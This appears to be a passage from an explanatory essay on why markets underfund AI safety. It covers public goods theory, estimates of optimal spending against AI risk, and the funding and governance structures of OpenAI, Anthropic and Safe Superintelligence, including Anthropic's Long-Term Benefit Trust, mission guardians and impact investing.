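Some safety work does earn money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a developer that supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad advice, the agency may lose business or face a penalty, so it has a reason to pay the developer for a safer model or do extra training itself. Developers may also want to protect their reputations, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says could give them a stronger incentive to invest in safety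 than short-term competition suggests. It adds that few studies directly measure how much AI companies invest in safety.

These incentives are weaker when the harm falls on strangers, and for basic research, which costs a lot upfront and which rivals can use once someone publishes it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the product of joint safety research as "essentially a public good". A lab may therefore spend freely on stopping its chatbot from insulting customers and much less on finding out whether a far more capable system would obey its operators.

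### One good effort, or everyone's?

The street lamp and the free model have the same funding problem, but public goods differ in how many people have to contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three cases:

- The total depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions works roughly like this, because every tonne counts.
- The total depends on the smallest effort, which he called the weakest link. A flood wall protects a town only as well as its lowest section.
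- The total depends on the largest effort, or best shot. Once one country can deflect an asteroid, a second, weaker system adds little.

Scott Barrett applied similar categories to countries in a 2007 book, which *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009) reviews. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part, because the disease can spread again from the last place that has it. Slowing climate change requires most countries, but it can succeed without a small country such as Monaco. A single country could build an asteroid defence or a satellite navigation system for everyone.

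Hirshleifer found that people underfund best-shot projects more than projects that depend on the ordinary sum of contributions, even though a best-shot project needs only one willing payer. Each possible funder can hope that somebody else will pay for the whole thing. The shortfall is smallest for weakest-link projects, where anyone who does less lowers the result for themselves too. Harrison and Hirshleifer had people play these games in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the same pattern, although people generally free ride far less than traditional theory predicts.

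Barrett is more hopeful about best-shot goods when one country's own benefit exceeds the whole cost. A large country might pay for an asteroid defence just to protect its own people. None of the 1,000 institutions would benefit enough to do the same, because each gains $20 million from a model that costs $10 billion. Even a government whose citizens received a quarter of the benefit would gain only $5 billion, half the cost.

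Building a safety model is mostly a best-shot problem, because once one lab develops a safe and capable model and publishes it, a second one adds much less. But if the danger comes from whichever developer is least careful, adoption is a weakest-link problem, since nine labs could adopt the safe model and the tenth could still cause a disaster. A rival will readily switch if the safe model is as good and as cheap as its own. If switching would slow its progress or raise its costs, the rival would bear that burden while everyone shared the benefit.

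Even labs that adopt a better safety method may use some of the gain to move faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing labs that divide their computing power among research, safety and customers. When safety effort becomes more effective, the labs shift more computing power into research. In one case, research rose from 50% to 61% of the total, and the probability of a catastrophe fell only to 66%. Across the improvements tested, the extra speed cancelled 26% to 34% of the safety gain. The 66% depends heavily on the values chosen for the calculation, so it isn't a forecast, but the pattern is plausible. Most of the safety gain remains, so a free safety method would still be worth having.

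### Investors would suffer from a catastrophe too

Investors can't enjoy profits after a disaster that kills everyone, so why isn't self-interest enough to make them fund prevention?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) calculates what a selfish society would pay if it could decide as one person. US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per person (about $85,000).

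Jones's main case assumes a one-time 1% risk, ten years from now, that AI causes human extinction. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. The case also assumes that people care only about their own lives, not future generations. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

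| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The extinction risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. For the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, enough for 29 models at $10 billion each.

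By Jones's approximation, the first dollar of spending in the main case yields roughly $3 of benefit. If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would yield roughly 30 cents, and society should spend nothing. Spending nothing could also be the best choice if spending did little to lower the risk. Nobody has measured how well it works, so Jones guesses, giving equal weight to every possibility from no effect to a nearly complete one. On the other hand, his 1% risk is low compared with a survey of AI researchers that he cites, where the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the question. He also assumes that AI development will go ahead, so he doesn't compare this spending with the cost of slowing down.

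Jones estimates what society should spend in total, which doesn't show that any one person will pay. His calculation effectively applies Samuelson's condition, because it adds up the benefits to everyone. If the first dollar brings $3 of benefit spread over 340 million Americans, the person who gives it receives about a millionth of a cent. An investor who valued their life a thousand times as highly would receive about a thousandth of a cent. Jones writes that the labs' actions have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

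The risk of an AI disaster doesn't help an investor choose between companies unless the choice noticeably changes that risk. If every investment has a 5% chance of becoming worthless because of such a disaster, the investor will still prefer the company that pays the most in the other 95% of cases.

A large lab might be able to change the outcome, but it also wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes between two sources of the extra risk from racing: labs ignore harm that falls on others, and they compete to finish first. It attributes about 92% of the extra risk to the competition. If that is roughly right, even labs that cared about everyone's safety would have a strong reason to hurry, as long as each expected another lab to win.

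### Funds that own the whole market

An index fund or a large pension fund has much wider interests than a lab or a venture fund, because it may own a small part of almost every listed company. Investors sometimes call such a fund a universal owner. If one company's pollution damages the others, the fund loses money, so it should want the pollution to stop.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, and those companies receive all of the $20 billion benefit from the free model. If the fund paid the $10 billion cost itself, it would get back only $1 billion. But if it persuaded one of the companies to pay, it would bear 5% of the cost, or $500 million, and still receive $1 billion, for a gain of $500 million. This is a good argument because it doesn't require the fund to be generous. The fund can use its votes to make a company do something that hurts that company but benefits the market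 as a whole.

The company's other shareholders may object. If the company receives only $20 million of the benefit, a shareholder who owns no other companies loses almost their entire share of the $10 billion. Directors also normally have to consider what is good for their own company. The fund itself loses money if too little of the benefit goes to listed companies. If they received $8 billion of the $20 billion, the fund's 5% would be worth $400 million, less than its share of the cost. Much of the value of preventing a catastrophe or slowing climate change is in people's lives and health, and only part of that appears in company profits.

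Fund managers can also free ride on each other. A manager who campaigns for safety pays for the staff and legal advice, while competing funds that hold the same shares receive the same gains. If the manager charges a fee of 0.05% a year, a $500 million gain for clients brings in an extra $250,000 a year, which won't pay for much of a campaign.

A universal owner with equal stakes in all the leading AI labs would have no financial reason to support a race between them, because its returns wouldn't depend on which lab won. No fund can hold such stakes at present, because OpenAI is still private and only a small part of Anthropic is publicly traded. Founders, employees and early backers still have much more influence than universal owners, and developers in other countries may have the state as a shareholder. The argument may matter more if more labs list their shares, but it is currently stronger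 for climate change, since many large emitters are already listed.

### Do returns guide money well enough?

Critics sometimes underrate the case for investing where returns are highest. When businesses pay billions of dollars for an AI model, they show that they find it useful. If AI developers keep only a small part of the value they create, as Nordhaus found innovators generally do, then large profits may be a sign of much larger benefits to everyone else. AI research may also help the climate, for example through better software that reduces the energy that factories and buildings waste.

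Investors rank projects by the money they can collect, which matches the ranking by benefit to society only when owners collect similar shares of that benefit. Suppose two projects cost $1 billion each. One is worth $10 billion to society and its owners can collect 20%, or $2 billion. The other is worth $30 billion and its owners can collect 2%, or $600 million. Investors will fund the first and refuse the second, although the second is worth three times as much to society. They would prefer a third project that earned its owners $3 billion to either of these, even if it did $4 billion of damage to other people.

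The possible climate benefits of AI have the same problem. A factory will buy AI software that lowers its fuel bill, and emissions fall as a side effect. But an oil company can also use AI to drill more cheaply, and the software's developer earns the same from either customer. A carbon tax would make financial returns a better guide to climate benefit.

A for-profit company that makes something useless soon finds out because customers stop paying. Public funding can't easily copy this advantage, so a donor may fund a useless model for years. The example assumed that the free model was worth $20 billion, but nobody would know that in advance. Asking the 1,000 institutions what the model is worth to them wouldn't settle the question because, as Bergstrom points out, people may tell the truth about their preferences only when it is in their interest. An institution that expects somebody else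 to pay can exaggerate the model's value, and one that expects a bill based on its answer can understate it.

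## What happened when AI labs founded for public benefit needed billions?

The free model for 1,000 institutions was an invented example, but real AI labs have also tried to raise very large sums for a public purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all promised advanced AI that would be safe and good for humanity, but they offered funders different terms. OpenAI first asked for donations, later offered investors a limited share of its profits, and finally removed the limit. Anthropic sold shares from the start but let a group of outsiders choose most of its board. Safe Superintelligence sold shares before it had a product.

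### OpenAI's missing donations

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and others had committed $1 billion. The pledges weren't binding, and because OpenAI was a non-profit, the donors would own no part of it. According to emails that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk had suggested the figure because a smaller one would sound hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook, and he offered to cover whatever the others didn't give.

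OpenAI says it received about $137 million in cash, or about 14% of the headline figure, along with computing credits and discounts from cloud companies. It says less than a third of the cash came from Musk. The total was still far more than narrow self-interest would predict, but OpenAI's leaders had decided by 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. Musk agreed about the amount, writing in a 2018 email that even several hundred million wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

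The shortfall had causes besides free riding. OpenAI says Musk wanted majority ownership and control of a for-profit version. He left the board in 2018 after the others refused, and the lab lost its most prominent donor. A non-profit whose founders got along better might have raised more, but it is hard to imagine it raising billions every year.

### Profits up to a limit

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money and give employees a financial stake. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns beyond that would go to the non-profit.

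This limit required early investors to give up very little. Someone who wants 20% a year for ten years needs to get back about 6.2 times the stake on average, so a 6.2% chance of a hundredfold payoff is enough. The lower limits that OpenAI expected to set for later investors would matter more. With a sevenfold limit, close to Microsoft's target of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, the same investor would need an 88% chance of reaching the limit.

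Microsoft invested its first $1 billion four months after OpenAI began offering investors a share of its profits. That was about seven times as much cash as all the donors had given since 2015, although OpenAI had the same mission and still had no commercial product. The comparison overstates the effect of offering profits, because OpenAI had also recently demonstrated GPT-2, an unusually fluent language model, and Microsoft gained a large customer for its cloud. However, the University of Michigan, which had no cloud to sell, also invested once it could share in the profits.

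### The board fires its chief executive

The directors of OpenAI's non-profit still controlled everything, and their duty was to the mission. OpenAI warned investors in writing that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired Altman, by then the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

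The directors could legally dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have ruined the sale. OpenAI had issued those shares because it couldn't compete for researchers on salary alone, but the shares also gave employees a reason to resist a board that put the mission first.

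### From capped profits to ordinary shares

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a further change that would have ended the non-profit's control. It said that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Some investors had made part of their money conditional on a restructuring. Critics, including former employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. They argued that the public had been promised both the non-profit's control and the profits above the limits. After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI kept the non-profit in charge.

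In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may legally weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The restructuring removed the limits on investors' profits and gave the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the shares. The foundation appoints all of the company's directors, and its safety committee can veto decisions about safety.

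Whether the public gained from that exchange depends on how much OpenAI is eventually worth. Suppose the old limits had allowed investors and employees to take at most $1 trillion between them. If the company were worth $5 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the old rules, compared with $1.3 trillion from a 26% stake. If it were worth $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the old rules and $260 billion under the new ones. Ignoring later share issues and a warrant that could give the Foundation more stock, the new rules are better for the non-profit if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse if it has the enormous success that the limits were designed for.

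Musk had sued, accusing OpenAI of abandoning the charitable purpose he had given money for. OpenAI answered that he had supported a for-profit company as long as he could run it. By then he also owned a competitor. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. The jury was deciding one donor's legal claims, not whether the restructuring was good for everyone else.

### Anthropic's first backers and later ones

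Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on AI risk, led its first investment round of $124 million. Another early investor was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he planned to give his fortune away. These backers may have cared more about safety than a typical venture fund does, but they bought shares and could profit from them.

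Shares can also pass to people with different motives. FTX collapsed in 2022, and in 2024 its bankruptcy estate sold shares from a roughly 8% stake in Anthropic to institutional buyers for $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile on a site for investors. The estate's job was to recover money for FTX's creditors, so it had little reason to care what the buyers thought about AI safety.

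Altruistic money soon became a very small part of Anthropic's funding. The company's first round was less than a thousandth of the $141 billion it had raised by the time it filed to go public. Amazon alone had committed up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on milestones, according to Augment.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders expected this pressure. When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it justified the trust by arguing that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price, but the general public has no contract with the company, so it cannot charge for the harm it suffers. The larger these externalities are, the less an ordinary board serves the public, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors.

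Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, which allows directors to consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to add that accountability. The five trustees have no financial interest in the company, choose their own successors and elect most of the board.

The stock market listing in November 2026 added another layer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of shares:

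| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

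Through their share, the founders elect the directors the Trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, as Anthropic warned buyers, Class A holders generally can't change the outcome of any vote.

### Who can overrule the trustees?

The Trust's designers let a large enough majority of stockholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe this arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a failsafe for stockholders in case the experiment went wrong.

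For years outsiders couldn't judge how strong the Trust was, because Anthropic hadn't published the details. AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies' safety practices, complained in 2024 that the company had never shown that the trustees could do anything its stockholders disliked. As late as October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no way in the company's charter for shareholders to override the Trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the Trust's private agreement. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus later that month.

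After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Outside shareholders seem unable to do so without the founders, who hold just over half the general vote. The listing therefore protects the trustees better from outside shareholders than from the founders and employees they are supposed to oversee.

The trustees' role is also narrower than the Trust's name suggests. They have no authority over strategy or daily management and act mainly by choosing directors, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded a research centre on aligning AI with human intentions. In late 2026 the four trustees were a health charity executive, a national security expert, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz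 thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Shareholders who want more safety also have little power. Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside investors can enforce the Trust agreement in court only if they have held at least 10% of the ordinary voting shares for a year and keep that much throughout the case. A tenth of the whole company was worth about $175 billion on the first day of trading. The threshold is lower because non-voting shares don't count, but very few investors could reach it.

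### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic tells buyers on the cover of its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), that it must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. If they did, the discount did not prevent the largest public offering on record. Buyers may have decided that the mission would rarely cost them much.

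Anthropic gave them some reason to think so. Mowshowitz expected its SEC filing to say more about the dangers of AI. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wants to look like a normal business. The filing does mention the danger. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a passage on concerns, including some within the company, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also admits that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around them.

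The company says it may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Under its safety policy, Sharma explains, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems make the risk unavoidable. The extra check is sensible here because every lab in a race can make that argument about the others.

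Sharma recommends that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic's revenue rose by a little over $5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, so a delay that stopped one such quarter of growth would cost roughly that much in sales. The company has $131 billion in hand and could easily survive that loss. But it has promised to pay at least $441 billion for computing power, whether or not it has a new model to sell, and a series of long delays would make those bills much harder to pay.

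Anthropic is much less willing to slow down by itself. In Mowshowitz's reading, it will allow outside evaluators into the company, but will adopt broader measures to pace AI development only if the rest of the industry does too. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve their successors. This is the problem of the 1,000 institutions again, because a faster rival may cancel most of any safety a lab gains by slowing down alone.

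Anthropic did accept a serious cost in one recent case. It refused terms that would have let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then announced that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence department named it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. It warns shareholders that the dispute could drive away other customers whatever the courts decide. The net cost is uncertain because the refusal may appeal to some customers and employees, but a company that cared only about the next year's sales would probably have accepted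 the military's terms.

### Safe Superintelligence and the missing product

Ilya Sutskever, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to fire Altman, left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said its only product would be a safe AI far more capable than people. In July 2026 Nvidia invested $5 billion in the company, which still had nothing on sale.

An investor who wants a 20% annual return for ten years and sees a one-in-twenty chance of success would need the $5 billion stake to be worth about $620 billion if the company succeeded. A company that built a safe superintelligence first might be worth much more.

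Nvidia differs from a typical investor because Safe Superintelligence may spend some of the money on Nvidia's chips. But the venture firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz, which don't sell chips, had joined Safe Superintelligence's $1 billion round in 2024, when it was a few months old. They were buying a stake that might pay off later.

Like Safe Superintelligence, early OpenAI had no revenue, a famous group of researchers and a mission to make advanced AI go well. Its donors gave about $137 million over several years, while Safe Superintelligence got 36 times as much from a single investor. Much of that gap exists because investors had seen by 2026 how much money AI could make. Still, a lab can raise billions without revenue. If Safe Superintelligence had promised to give its system away and pay its funders nothing, Nvidia might have hoped for some chip sales, but the venture firms would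 have had no financial reason to invest.

Sutskever's company also gave no outsiders the power to overrule its investors, and according to Gioino, neither did the lab founded by Mira Murati, another senior researcher who left OpenAI. Both founders were at OpenAI during the 2023 crisis.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case against guardians

Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) think those founders chose wisely. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* studies what they call mission guardians, people whom investors didn't appoint but who can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually say guardians do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and a goal such as benefiting humanity is too vague for anyone to reward them for achieving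 it. They can therefore hurt investors and their own mission at the same time.

The main evidence is Unilever's purchase of Ben & Jerry's in 2000. As part of the deal, Unilever agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Any conflicts stayed private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold Unilever securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, against the board's wishes.

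Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement. The board was not to blame for all of that. Unilever's costs were rising quickly, and in January 2022 investors reacted badly to its failed £50 billion bid for GSK's consumer health business. How much the guardians hurt shareholders is less clear than the harm they did to their own cause.

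The second case is OpenAI's 2023 crisis, in which the company's directors put investors' money at risk to remove Altman, but he ended up with more control. Several safety-minded researchers later left, some to start competitors. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's new structure constrains its directors no more than the old one did, although he doesn't expect the current directors to do anything drastic. He also said that if the structure makes a stock market listing difficult, he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general for looser terms.

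Fried and Reiter know of only three firms with guardians of this kind. The two where investors couldn't remove the guardians both had a crisis. But even if only half of all such arrangements failed, any two would both fail a quarter of the time. Successes are also less likely to be reported than crises, because a guardian who persuades managers to drop a harmful plan may leave no public record. The twenty calm years at Ben & Jerry's could include successes of this kind. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

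Another plausible reading of the OpenAI case is that the directors failed because they had too little practical power, since employees and Microsoft could have rebuilt the company without them. A board with the staff's support, or a law that applied to every lab, might have succeeded.

Novo Nordisk and Hershey are also among the companies that have both a controlling foundation or trust and outside investors, but they haven't had the same trouble. Fried and Reiter explain that the missions of those controlling bodies fit well with profit. Patagonia's owners have a mission that could cost a lot of money, but the company has no outside investors to upset. An AI lab that needs billions can't easily copy either arrangement.

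Anthropic's arrangement looked better to them because investors could dismiss the trustees. Fried expected that the trustees, knowing this, would push the company gently and back off when investors strongly objected. He said this in June 2026, before Anthropic published its plan to give the founders 50.1% of the vote. If investors now need the founders' help to dismiss the trustees, they have less protection than he assumed.

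### When would a guardian help?

The case for guardians is that shareholders may ignore harm to people outside the company. Suppose a new model would earn shareholders $10 billion but has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage to everyone else, an average loss of $50 billion. Shareholders who care only about their returns would release it, but a guardian who counts everyone's losses would refuse, leaving the world $40 billion better off on average.

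That gain depends on what other labs do. If there is a 90% chance that a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway, refusing prevents only a tenth of the expected damage, or $5 billion, and costs shareholders $10 billion. Fried and Reiter similarly object that companies without guardians will rush to take the opportunities that guarded companies give up. They accept that guardians inside AI labs could benefit society, particularly because governments struggle to regulate a technology that changes quickly, but they don't expect many companies to appoint them voluntarily.

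A guardian is most useful, then, when a lab is well ahead of its rivals, or when the danger comes from something only that lab is doing. A lead of six to twelve months, the half-life Rolfes estimated, would leave a guardian some room to insist on a few more months of testing, but not to stop for years.

### The safety that customers buy

Much of what AI companies call safety is also good for business. A bank that uses an AI agent wants one that follows instructions, keeps clients' data private and doesn't delete its records. If $200 million of research makes the agent reliable enough to bring in $300 million of extra profit, any listed company has reason to fund that research.

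Suppose another $200 million project makes it harder for terrorists to use the model to design a weapon. It prevents $2 billion of expected harm but saves the company only $50 million in lawsuits and lost reputation, so the company loses $150 million. Bank customers wouldn't pay much more for this protection, because they would be about as safe if they bought from a competitor.

Many projects serve both the public and the company's commercial interests. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the company's research on safety and on how models work internally as having both public benefit and for-profit value. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Fixing those flaws benefits everyone who relies on the software, and the work is also good advertising for a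 company that sells AI to security teams. Research on how models work may likewise prevent both mistakes that would embarrass the company and catastrophes that would harm the public.

This overlap is the best reason to expect a profit-seeking lab to produce some public safety as a by-product. It also makes the lab's incentives hard for outsiders to judge, because the lab might spend even a large safety budget entirely on things customers would have paid for anyway.

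Shareholders' interests overlap least with the public's in the worst disasters, partly because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Anthropic causes $10 trillion of damage, an average harm of $100 billion. Even if a court made the company pay out everything it had, its shareholders would lose about $1.75 trillion at the first-day price, or $17.5 billion on average. They would therefore refuse to spend $50 billion to remove the risk entirely, although doing so would prevent $100 billion of harm on average. Insurance can't easily fill the gap. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

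Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus covers harm to other people only where it might cost the company money. He proposes a second document about the risks to the public. A prospectus is meant to inform buyers of shares, so the omission is unsurprising, but it shows which harms the company has to count as financial risks.

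Anthropic may still pay for more public safety than its shareholders would choose. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders own roughly a tenth of the company and control just over half the general vote. If they give up a dollar of the company's profit to make AI safer for everyone, they lose about ten cents and other shareholders lose the rest. The trustees who elect most of the board lose nothing. Bearing little or none of the cost makes it easier for them to protect the public, if they want to, but also easier to spend other people's money on a mistake.

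## How much will investors and donors give up for the public good?

Some investors knowingly accept a lower return for a good cause. Economists who studied venture capital found that these investors give up about three percentage points of return a year. That could help a cheap solar farm or a cement plant, but not a project that earns nothing. Donors expect no return, but they have far less money to spend. Their grants for AI safety research came to a little over $100 million in 2024, roughly what Anthropic now spends on computing in a day. People with new fortunes in AI shares could change that if they sell the shares and give the money away.

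### What investors accept

Concessionary capital is money that investors expect to earn less than the market return. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) looked for it in about 24,000 investments that some 3,500 investors made in venture funds between 1995 and 2014. Only 159 of the 4,659 funds counted as impact funds, which had to state a social or environmental aim alongside profit. A fund that bought clean energy companies just to make money didn't qualify.

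The impact funds earned 4.7 points a year less than similar funds. That alone doesn't show generosity, because their backers may have expected to do better. So the researchers studied the choices investors made among the funds that were raising money each year. They forecast each fund's return from what investors could have known at the time, and then estimated:

return given up = pull of an impact aim ÷ pull of one extra point of expected return

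If an impact aim attracts investors as strongly as three extra percentage points of annual return would, they are in effect willing to give up three points a year for it. The estimate of how much they would give up was 2.5 to 3.7 points a year.

Bad forecasts make investors look less interested in returns than they are, which shrinks the denominator and inflates the estimate. The estimate stayed positive after Barber and colleagues corrected for this and allowed for investors who couldn't get into the funds they wanted.

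Investors varied widely around the average. Development organisations, banks, insurers and public pension funds gave up the most, and foundations gave up a little in some of the calculations. University endowments and private pension funds gave up nothing, according to RAFI's *Impact Investing*, a summary of the study. Klement's *The most important paper to understand ESG investing* puts the sacrifice at about 1.3 points in North America and zero in Asia.

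Law explains some of this. Investors under the American pension rules described earlier were less willing to accept a lower return. Banks have the opposite incentive because an American law, the Community Reinvestment Act, presses them to invest where they do business. Part of the measured goodwill is therefore the cost of complying with rules, as when a bank accepts a poor return to please its regulator.

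An investor who gives up three percentage points of return a year is making a substantial gift. At 15% a year, $100 million grows to $405 million in ten years. Giving up 2.5 to 3.7 points reduces that to between $292 million and $325 million, or 20% to 28% less. The effect is about the same as donating that share of the money at the start and investing the rest at 15%.

That could be enough for some climate projects. The first cement plant in the earlier example would return 3.4% a year on average, so an investor who usually wants 7% could just about accept it. But the estimate comes from venture funds, and investors may be less willing to accept a low return from a single factory with a 40% chance of failure.

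### Paying for the feeling

Barber and colleagues could only compare funds that had an impact aim with funds that didn't, so they couldn't tell whether investors would give up more for a fund that did more good.

Heeb, Kölbel, Paetzold and Zeisberger tested that in an experiment published as *Do Investors Care About Impact?* (2023). They offered investors a choice of investments and told them how much carbon dioxide each would save. They also expressed the amounts as trees planted, kilometres of air travel and days of an average European's emissions to make them easier to picture, according to Altiorem's *Do investors care about impact?*.

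Investors were willing to pay a substantial amount for a sustainable investment, but not significantly more for one that saved more carbon. This was true even of dedicated impact investors. When investors compared several sustainable options, they considered which did more good, but not how much good each did in total. They also felt good about choosing a sustainable investment, whatever its impact.

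Economists call this feeling a warm glow. Someone who cared about the carbon itself might give up $50 to save one tonne and several hundred dollars to save ten, while someone motivated by the warm glow would pay about $50 in either case. In a presentation of the work, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) warned that this gives fund managers a reason to market funds that make investors feel good instead of funds that have more impact. They suggested stating impact in monetary terms, or designing labels so that the most satisfying choice is also the most useful one.

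The result is bad news for very large public goods, because a project that does a thousand times as much good as a typical impact fund can't expect its backers to give up a thousand times as much. A safety model is at a further disadvantage because its main benefit might be a slightly lower chance of a disaster, which is harder to picture than a planted tree.

### The discount on green shares

When enough investors prefer green companies, they bid up those companies' shares, and a buyer who pays more for the same profits earns a lower return. Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor, in *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium*, built a model of this. Compared with an equally risky company that is neither green nor polluting, the taste for green lowers a company's expected return by:

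return given up = investors' average taste for greenness × how green the company is

The discount on a green company's return is the average of what investors would give up to own it, weighted by their wealth. If people with half the money would give up two percentage points of return a year, and the rest would give up nothing, the discount is one point. The green investors give up one point for something worth two to them, and Pastor and colleagues call the difference an "investor surplus". Polluting companies have to offer higher returns, which attract the investors who don't care.

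Investors accept lower expected returns on green shares partly because they like owning them. Some also buy them as insurance, which requires no goodwill, because green companies may do well when climate news is bad. Green shares can still do well for a while despite their lower expected returns, because their prices jump if customers and investors suddenly become keener on green products. Someone who looked only at those years could wrongly conclude that green investors give up no returns.

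The discount is useful to a company with something to sell. If shareholders and lenders accepted a return one percentage point lower on the solar farm described earlier, the price its owners need would fall from about $44 to just over $40 per megawatt-hour.

Investors' willingness to accept lower returns doesn't help fund a free AI model, because the model earns no income to pay them. An investor who gave up 3.7 percentage points, accepting 16.3% a year instead of 20%, would still need $10 billion to grow to about $45 billion over ten years. Even an investor who wanted no return would need the $10 billion back. Anyone who funds the free model loses the whole sum and is therefore a donor.

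### Should companies follow their shareholders' consciences?

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make as much money as they legally can and let shareholders give to good causes themselves. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in 2017 that companies should pursue their shareholders' welfare, which includes their ethical wishes, and not just the highest share price.

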